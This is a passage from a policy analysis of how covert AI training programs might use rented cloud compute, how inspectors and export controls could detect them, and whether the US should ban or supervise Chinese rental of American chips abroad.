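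Developers that operate openly accept the risk of being cut off. Some leading developers mainly use rented capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). SpaceX's filing for its share offering, quoted by Willison (2026), shows that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute through May 2029, under a contract that either side can end on 90 days' notice. Anthropic would probably not have signed if the possibility of cutoff made rented chips unsuitable for frontier work.

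The fifth premise is therefore usually false as a claim about lost computing time, but it becomes much more plausible when the harm from discovery is included. Unlike hardware faults in a program's own chips, a cutoff can reveal who was behind the program, who supplied it and how far it had got, and it can lead to sanctions on companies that had nothing to do with the cluster. The provider may also still hold the tenant's stored files, and its government could order it to preserve them.

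### A known tenant with a hidden purpose

In the first case, a company rents compute under its own name and trains language models, as it says it does, but one of them is for a purpose that the United States or an inspectorate would object to, such as attacking computer networks. The provider knows who the customer is and how large the cluster is, but it has nothing to report.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which proposes six layers of checks on large-scale AI work, gives the example of a major AI company declaring that it is spending $1 billion worth of compute on weather simulations, which should raise suspicion. A company with a secret frontier program could avoid that suspicion by declaring that the compute is for language models, which would be true but incomplete.

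This program can stay hidden only if its ordinary business plausibly needs the chips, the people who know its real purpose keep quiet, and nobody connects the finished model with its later use. The last condition may be hard to meet, because outsiders can sometimes trace the effects of a model that is useful to a military or an intelligence service.

An open link to a state doesn't necessarily put providers off. Tan counts at least eleven Chinese entities with state ties that sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries. Since November 2026, providers have needed a license to rent compute above the threshold to a Chinese tenant, so BIS would learn the tenant's name and roughly how much compute it had, but would have to find out the purpose some other way. A program that keeps only its purpose secret is the most realistic covert program to run on rented compute,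 because its operators don't mind revealing the facts that renting exposes.

### A tenant with a hidden owner

A program that can't use its real name, perhaps because its owner is on the Entity List, needs a company to sign the rental contract for it. To perform 10^26 operations in 100 days, that company would have to rent about 13,000 B200s. If the provider had to buy them first, at the roughly $53,000 per chip that Datasection paid, they would cost nearly $700 million. Few providers could pay that without borrowing, and a bank will want evidence that an unknown customer can pay the rent.

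The provider, its bank and its server maker would all have to believe the company's account of where its money came from until the run was over, and the engineers using the cluster would have to avoid giving themselves away. The reported rentals give some idea of how long the secret might last. Newspapers reported on INF Tech's cluster about a month after its servers were in place, and on Tencent's reported use of Datasection's chips about five months after the Japanese company agreed to buy them. A run of 100 days falls between those two intervals.

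These companies weren't trying very hard to hide, so a determined program might last longer, but no government had yet told their providers to be suspicious. A hidden owner could plausibly complete one run of this size before being identified. It would be much harder to keep a program going for several years, renting larger clusters each time under the same invented customer's name. Inspectors would also be more likely than the provider to detect the program, since with access to both bank and provider records they could compare them.

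### Use spread over several providers

If a program were split among providers so that each saw only part of it, none would see a customer large enough to worry about. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this splitting "compute structuring", after the practice of dividing bank deposits to keep each below the reporting threshold. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) concludes that it will be hard to detect unless providers share information. Providers have no general arrangement for sharing it, and the remote-access rule doesn't appear to create one.

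Whether one training run can be divided like this depends partly on engineering. Standard training needs very fast links between all the chips. In low-communication training, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the sites only occasionally average what the copies have learned, so ordinary internet connections can be fast enough.

The price is wasted work. Rahman estimates it by multiplying three main factors:

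useful share of compute = share left after infrequent averaging × share left after compressing the data sent × share left after combining different copies.

The first two usually cause a loss of up to about 10 percent. Combining copies causes a much larger loss, because copies that have learned from different data pull the average in different directions. Across Rahman's simulated runs, the share left after this step was between 15 and 90 percent, and it fell as the number of copies grew. Small sites cause a further loss because they have little memory, so the developer has to train a smaller model than its total compute would justify.

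The largest published run of this kind trained Covenant-72B, a model with about 73 billion weights, using 4.8 × 10^23 operations. That is about 1/7 of the operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, 1/200 of 10^26, and 1/2,000 of those used to train GPT-6 Astra. Covenant-72B matched the quality of Llama 2 70B, a model of similar size that Meta released in 2023.

Rahman's simulation suggests that a developer could exceed every existing or proposed limit on training compute using only sites that each have the capacity of 16 H100s and household internet speeds. But efficiency falls quickly with scale. To reach the equivalent of 10^26 operations, the developer would have to buy about $3.8 billion of hardware, and the model would be no better than one that a single cluster could train with about 2 × 10^25. Rahman based the efficiency figures on experiments with at most 16 copies of models with up to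 16 billion weights, and acknowledges substantial uncertainty above 10^26.

These results don't transfer directly to rented chips, because Rahman imagines a developer that owns hardware regulators don't know about, whereas a provider already has records of the chips it rents out. A tenant that used a few large data centers would be a big enough customer for each provider to question. Spreading the work across many small ones would lose more compute and involve more sellers, contracts and payments, any of which could give the tenant away.

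A frontier program could succeed this way only if methods that developers have publicly demonstrated at 4.8 × 10^23 operations worked at 200 times that scale, and if none of the providers shared information with each other. That seems unlikely today for a full training run, but it could change within a few years because large companies such as Google are working on the same methods for reasons unrelated to secrecy. Reinforcement learning is already easier to divide among sites, so as it takes up more of the total compute, a program could do more of its work at sites without fast connections to each other.

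### A provider that the concealing state controls

In the last imagined program, the state that wants to keep the secret also controls the provider, which sees everything, knows exactly who the customer is and tells nobody. Renting exposes a program because the owner of the chips has its own interests and can refuse the customer. Here the owner takes orders from the customer's government, so the program in effect has its own chips, even if it signs a contract and pays to use them.

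The location of those chips still matters. In another country, even a provider secretly controlled by the state depends on people outside the state's control for its building, electricity and replacement parts. It could lose its building, just as Speedmatrix is losing its space at DayOne. If the chips were in the concealing state's own territory, the provider wouldn't have to depend on even these outsiders.

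Under an international agreement, this problem would be larger for the United States than for China. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. An American government that wanted to hide a program from inspectors could place it with an American cloud company and forbid the company to talk about it. The inspectors would then have records from the developer and the provider, but the same government could control both.

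### What inspectors could get from providers

When the provider is independent, its records should agree with the developer's, so each set can be checked against the other. The developer declares what it trained and on how many chips, and the provider declares how many chips it rented to the developer and for how long. If an inspectorate collected such declarations from every provider, it could add up each customer's total and notice a program spread over several providers. Providers would have to disclose some confidential customer information, but only to the inspectorate.

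Declarations can leave things out, so proposals for verifying agreements add ways to find undeclared chips. A registry could follow each chip from the factory to the data center, which would reveal chips missing from the declarations. Inspectors could also check a building's design during construction for hidden rooms that could hold extra machines. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that tracking chips and protecting whistleblowers could work even if a developer divided its training among many small clusters. Neither method depends on recognizing a large cluster. A program that spread to ordinary home electronics would escape checks built around AI chips, but nobody has come near training a frontier model that way.

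Inspectors could check what the chips are doing by repeating a random part of a declared calculation and comparing the results. A developer that had secretly used the chips for something else would struggle to produce a matching record. Other proposals include attaching secure hardware to each chip to enforce limits on its use, and slowing the connections between chips so that they could run models but not train large ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that slowing connections is feasible with existing technology but has numerous drawbacks. It estimates that the more effective mechanisms would take at least two years to develop.

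Rahman's review of countermeasures reaches a similar conclusion. It finds that monitoring internet traffic and capping connection speeds would probably fail against a capable developer, and that registries, whistleblowers, limits on the memory and compute of unregistered clusters, and ordinary intelligence work would do better. *The Closing Window* also suggests lowering the size threshold for monitoring clusters, but warns that this would make tracking compute harder and more intrusive.

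Rented chips would be relatively easy to monitor because their owner keeps records, wants to stay in business and can let inspectors into the building. An agreement could require every provider to register its clusters as a condition of buying more chips, much as BIS now requires checks on customers. These measures would not help if the state hiding the program controlled the provider. In that case, the proposals rely on counting chips and on people willing to reveal the program.

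### Smuggled and domestic chips compared

A covert program that doesn't rent has to get its chips some other way, and each way exposes it to different people.

| Source of chips | Outsiders who may learn of the program while it gets the chips | Outsiders who may learn of it while it runs | What they can do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad from an independent provider | Provider, lender, server maker | Provider, host, host government | Stop the chips |
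| Smuggled | Sellers, shippers, customs officers | Few, apart from foreign intelligence services | Block further shipments; the chips keep running |
| Made at home | Foreign suppliers of manufacturing equipment and parts, who can't tell what the chips are for | Few, apart from foreign intelligence services | Restrict the equipment and parts |

Smuggling chips is risky mainly until they arrive, because a failed shipment can lead investigators to the buyer. Renting compute is less risky at first, but the risk lasts as long as the rental, because the provider can learn something new about the tenant or change its mind at any time.

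Smuggled chips could in principle support a frontier run. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. At $53,000 each, that would be about 57,000 Blackwell chips, enough for 10^26 operations in a little over three weeks if they were all in one cluster. The chips are almost certainly spread out, since smugglers sell to many buyers in small lots, and a program that tried to gather so many in one place would attract attention, at least inside China.

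Chinese chips avoid the problem of acquisition almost entirely but offer less compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, or about 78,000 H100 equivalents based on the August estimate for Colossus 2. If a developer could use Huawei's chips as efficiently as Nvidia's, which is doubtful, the site could perform 10^26 operations in less than six weeks but would need about a year for a run the size of GPT-6 Astra. A Chinese state program would therefore have little need to risk renting abroad to train a model like most of Anthropic's in 2026. But it would not have enough chips at home to match the largest American runs, and renting enough abroad would require a contract nearly 400 times BIS's licensing threshold.

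Outsiders know about a site as large as Horinger and can estimate its capacity, but they can't easily tell what its machines are training. A state that wanted to hide only the purpose of a training run could place it there among ordinary commercial work, and no foreign company would have billing records naming the customer.

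## Whether closing the rental route makes AI development harder to see

American policymakers disagree about how much it would matter if Chinese developers moved from rented chips to sites like Horinger. Some want to close the rental route because it gives a rival the benefit of the chips. Others argue that a provider can monitor a tenant and end the service, so supervised rental is safer than driving the rival to chips that no outsider can monitor or turn off.

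### The case for closing it

The strongest opposition to renting comes from Congress. When BIS announced the remote-access rule, John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee on the CCP, said that America's best AI chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". In January he had praised the Remote Access Security Act because it "brings our laws into the digital age", according to Gear Live. Mike Lawler, the bill's House sponsor, called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in export controls. Its Senate sponsors are Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. Outside Congress, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes remote access as "a path of least resistance" for companies that can't import the chips.

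Their main premise is that a rival benefits from the calculations wherever the chips are. Tan reports two more. The first is that if Chinese developers can use American chips to match American models sooner and more cheaply, they may take customers from the companies that paid for the original research. The second is that Washington can ask more in return for an export license if Chinese companies can't rent something better instead.

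Some supporters of strict controls also worry about AI systems that build their successors. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, attributes to Anthropic and others the view that the United States has only a limited time to use its lead in compute before such systems arrive. On this view, the United States can safely slow its AI development only if China does too. The argument is much weaker if the systems' effects would be gradual and would not give the first country to build one a decisive lead.

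Closing the route also avoids a basic weakness of supervision. Evicting a tenant doesn't recover a model the tenant has already trained and copied, so a provider that discovers the model's purpose after the training run can only prevent later runs.

### The case for supervised rental

Hardly anyone seems to have argued for supervised rental as a complete policy. Tan sets out most of the reasoning for it while reporting both sides, but concludes that the US government will eventually have to restrict cloud access if it keeps trying to deny China frontier AI. The case for supervised rental also draws on Heim and colleagues' point that a cloud provider can single out one customer, which a chip ban cannot do.

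In 2023, CSET also advised against controlling cloud access, but mainly because it thought the controls wouldn't work. BIS could restrict the service only by regulating "U.S. persons", meaning American citizens, residents and companies, so a foreign provider could avoid the controls by keeping Americans off its China sales team. The 2026 rule avoids this problem by controlling the chips. Hanna Dohmen and Jacob Feldgoise, who had worked on the CSET analysis, called the new rule "long-overdue" in an article with Sam Bresnick (Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*).

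The case for supervised rental depends on the claims that renting lets the United States see what Chinese developers are doing and cut off their access to the chips if it needs to.

The claim about visibility is strongest for American cloud companies. Tan points out that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information from them about foreigners abroad. But most of the reported rentals were with companies such as Indosat and Datasection, which had no general duty to report to the US government. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 7 August 2026) reported that a US agency was still mapping how Chinese companies rented chips overseas, more than three years after newspapers began writing about such rentals. The providers knew their customers, but the US government apparently did not have complete information about the trade, which was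 mostly legal.

Closer supervision might also drive away the customers it is meant to watch, as Tan suspects American intelligence gathering already has. A developer with nothing to hide might accept a monitored cluster to get better chips, but one with a secret purpose would have more reason to use worse chips at home.

The claim about withdrawal has held up better. On 18 November Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule for the company's next models, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026). Lau added that this applied no matter when a company had begun leasing abroad. Chinese companies evidently needed the rented chips, so the threat to take them away gave the United States some leverage. The United States has now largely carried out that threat, but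 it could recover some leverage by granting licenses that it can later revoke.

### Nvidia's commercial argument

Nvidia argues that foreign developers who use American chips come to depend on them, and switching to Huawei's chips is indeed slow. Jensen Huang says tighter controls would speed up China's efforts to do without American chips and waste the chance to keep it dependent.

Nvidia has a financial interest in this conclusion because it sells the chips that go into the rented clusters. Megaspeed was once its largest customer in Southeast Asia. Nvidia also earns money whether a data center runs American or Chinese models, and Bresnick and colleagues note that it helps companies deploy several Chinese models on its hardware. This interest doesn't make Nvidia wrong, but its argument has little to do with supervision and would apply equally to chips sold outright to Chinese companies,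 which no cloud provider could watch or turn off.

The evidence on dependence is mixed. Lau's complaint shows that Tencent still relied on advanced foreign chips. But Beijing was already pushing companies toward domestic chips even while they could rent Nvidia's abroad. Lau expects Chinese companies to rely on domestic chips in the long run, which fits Huang's prediction. His expectation doesn't show how much the rule will speed up the change.

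Nvidia has become more cautious since the scandal. Chan reports that it is "no longer shipping" chips including the H200 to China, even though the Trump administration had approved some sales.

### How much demand has to go elsewhere

Estimates made before the rule suggest that it could displace a great deal of computing. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts China's remote access at the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Chan reports that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October that overseas data centers could supply roughly a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. If they supplied none, China's other sources would have to grow by half to replace that share.

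The estimate for 2026 is much higher than published deals would suggest. The four clusters that reporters had described in detail by the end of 2025 would come to about 42,000 H100 equivalents, or 4 percent of 1 million. The market grew quickly in 2026, and the estimate could be far too high. But if it is roughly right, the public knew about only a small part of the rentals, which is another reason to doubt that unsupervised renting made Chinese AI development easy to see.

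Some developers who lose access to rented chips may not replace them for now. Lau was describing companies with less advanced compute to work with, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that American AI companies were also clamping down on methods Chinese developers had relied on. The policy would make development harder to see only to the extent that developers found other chips, because canceling a training run does not hide any development.

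### Where it could go

Domestic chips are the most likely long-term replacement for rented overseas compute. The largest Chinese companies are already shifting some spending to them, and Alibaba makes its own AI chip, the Zhenwu V900. But Bresnick and colleagues say China can't make enough advanced chips even for its own companies. Replacing the equivalent of 1 million H100s would take about 13 sites the size of Horinger. Satellite images and power use can reveal sites that large, but the companies inside are under the Chinese government's authority.

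Rhodium Group compares two policies by the ratio of compute installed in the United States to compute available to Chinese firms. Under the first, Chinese firms rent compute through large American cloud companies. Under the second, the United States enforces strict controls on remote access and smuggling and stops licensing H200 sales. The results for 2030 depend heavily on how fast Chinese chipmaking grows.

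| Policy | US advantage in 2030 if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | US advantage if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Renting through American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

Assuming the same American total in every case, strict controls would leave Chinese firms with about 70 percent less compute than supervised renting if their chip industry grew slowly, and 40 percent less if it grew quickly. These figures come from scenarios that combine the effect of closing the rental route with that of two other measures, but they suggest that closing it would leave Chinese developers with much less compute even if domestic production went well. Rhodium considers a muddled policy between strict controls and supervised renting more likely than either.

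The second possible destination is the smuggling market, which was already large while renting was easy. Nanos and colleagues find that China records importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records exporting to China. Some of the gap has legitimate causes, because China records where goods were made while Taiwan records their first destination, and ordinary servers also pass through other countries. But servers from Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests that a substantial share were AI machines. The fact that both markets existed at once suggests that renting did not satisfy the demand for smuggled chips. It doesn't show how much more smuggling there would have been without renting, and trade figures for the months after the rule are not yet available.

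American authorities could see Chinese companies' AI work best in data centers in the United States, which those companies may still legally use. If Chinese tenants moved there, the rule would have made their work more visible to Washington. No large move had become public by early December, and the Remote Access Security Act could close this route too.

Foreign providers could also switch to Chinese chips. Tan warns that the cost of checking customers may push data centers to do so, and expects Southeast Asia's market for leased server space to grow 42 percent faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years. BIS would lose most of its influence over a provider that switched. However, Chinese suppliers have very few chips to export, so this is mainly a risk for later years.

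Chinese customers might instead sign smaller contracts with more providers, each of which would see less of the work. There is no public evidence yet that the rule has caused this.

SemiAnalysis, according to AIAIAI.FYI, expects Chinese laboratories to train models at home and serve users from abroad. If they do, foreign providers will no longer see the training, which regulators most want to watch, but will still see the finished models in use. The rule complicates this plan because it covers serving users as well as training. But when a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can run the model themselves. Bresnick and colleagues count at least 16 providers based outside China, including Amazon, that offer DeepSeek's latest model. Those companies are the users of the compute, so the rule doesn't treat it as compute for a Chinese company merely because the model is Chinese.

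So far, deals have fallen through, budgets are moving toward Chinese chips, and at least one large company expects delays. Moves to smuggling, American data centers, foreign providers with Huawei chips, and scattered contracts remain forecasts or possibilities.

### What later evidence would show

The case for closing the rental route would look stronger if Chinese developers kept postponing large models through 2027 while unexplained server imports fell. High rental prices inside China would also suggest that domestic and smuggled chips were not replacing the lost overseas compute. The price in the disputed Qingyang documents is a rough baseline from before the rule.

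The case for supervised rental would be stronger if closing the rental route left Chinese models keeping pace but foreign governments knowing less than before about where developers trained them and on how many chips. Rising imports of suspiciously expensive servers through new countries would point to smuggling. A rapid increase in foreign data centers that use Chinese chips would support the warning that controls drive customers to a rival supplier.

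Model quality alone would be a poor measure of the rule's effect. Better algorithms can hide a shortage of compute, and the end of H200 shipments and the American companies' measures against Chinese developers came at about the same time as the rule. The number of chips, their price and their location will be better evidence of what the rule itself did.

### China, Malaysia and Singapore respond

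Beijing called the rule "economic coercion". It can retaliate, as its restrictions on rare earths showed in 2025, and Rhodium thinks fear of this may keep Washington from fully enforcing strict controls. But China also has a reason not to fight hard for rented chips, since losing them gives its companies more incentive to buy domestic ones.

Malaysia has more to lose from a sudden end to the trade. It attracted 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) of data-center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mustaffa. On 18 November its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said operators should comply with the rule (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). He also wanted the United States to explain the licensing requirements and what they meant for services to third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip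 restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) adds that the government would notify 117 approved projects once Washington formally communicated its requirements.

A Malaysian proposal from the week before could matter more for supervision. On 12 November Johari said the government was considering a law to monitor data centers and their use of powerful chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Such a law could let Malaysia monitor all its providers at once, including those with Chinese chips. Washington would benefit only if Malaysia shared what it learned, and Malaysia might reasonably want to protect its customers' secrets.

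Singapore has been working with Malaysia and the United States against chip smuggling, according to Teoh. But it does not appear to have taken a public position on the remote-access rule.

### Licensed rental with reporting

BIS could choose a middle option between open renting and a ban by licensing large rentals on the condition that providers report on them. The remote-access rule already allows this, because BIS decides applications case by case. BIS would learn from applications about rentals that only the provider might have known about a year earlier. If BIS rejects nearly every application, it will learn who wanted the chips but not what they do afterwards.

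Tan suggests starting with strict identity checks on companies linked to the Entity List and audits when a customer passes a certain amount of compute. BIS could reserve its closest review of license applications for clusters large enough to train frontier models. Choosing that size is the hard part, since better algorithms keep reducing the compute a good model needs.

A provider would have to do considerably more than it does now. Before the rental began, it would find out who owned the customer and who would use the chips, and report the number of chips, the length of the contract and the declared purpose. During the rental, it would keep billing records and power and network readings, compare them with that declaration, and tell BIS if the users, owners or amount of compute changed. It would also have to admit auditors, and to suspend the service if BIS revoked the license. To add up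 a customer's total across providers, BIS would need reports from all of them in a common form.

For large clusters, the cost of monitoring looks manageable. Renting 2,304 chips, the number in Jakarta, at Datasection's Osaka price would bring in about $62 million a year. A $1 million monitoring team would take less than 2 percent of that. The number of cases also looks manageable, with only about 170 clusters to review if Chinese companies rent the equivalent of 1 million H100s in clusters the size of Jakarta's. Smaller clusters would mean more cases, and Tan notes that government auditors already found BIS overstretched by its work on physical exports.

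Reporting would also require legal changes or agreements in some countries, because the law does not always allow providers to share customer records. The tenant could agree to disclosure in the contract, but the Chinese government might forbid the tenant to give a foreign government that much information.

The arrangement would work only if unsupervised renting were harder to get. Otherwise, a customer that disliked the reporting could switch to a provider that didn't require any. Rhodium similarly says that both of its scenarios, including the one in which Chinese firms rent through American clouds, require Washington to shut down smuggling and unregulated remote access first.
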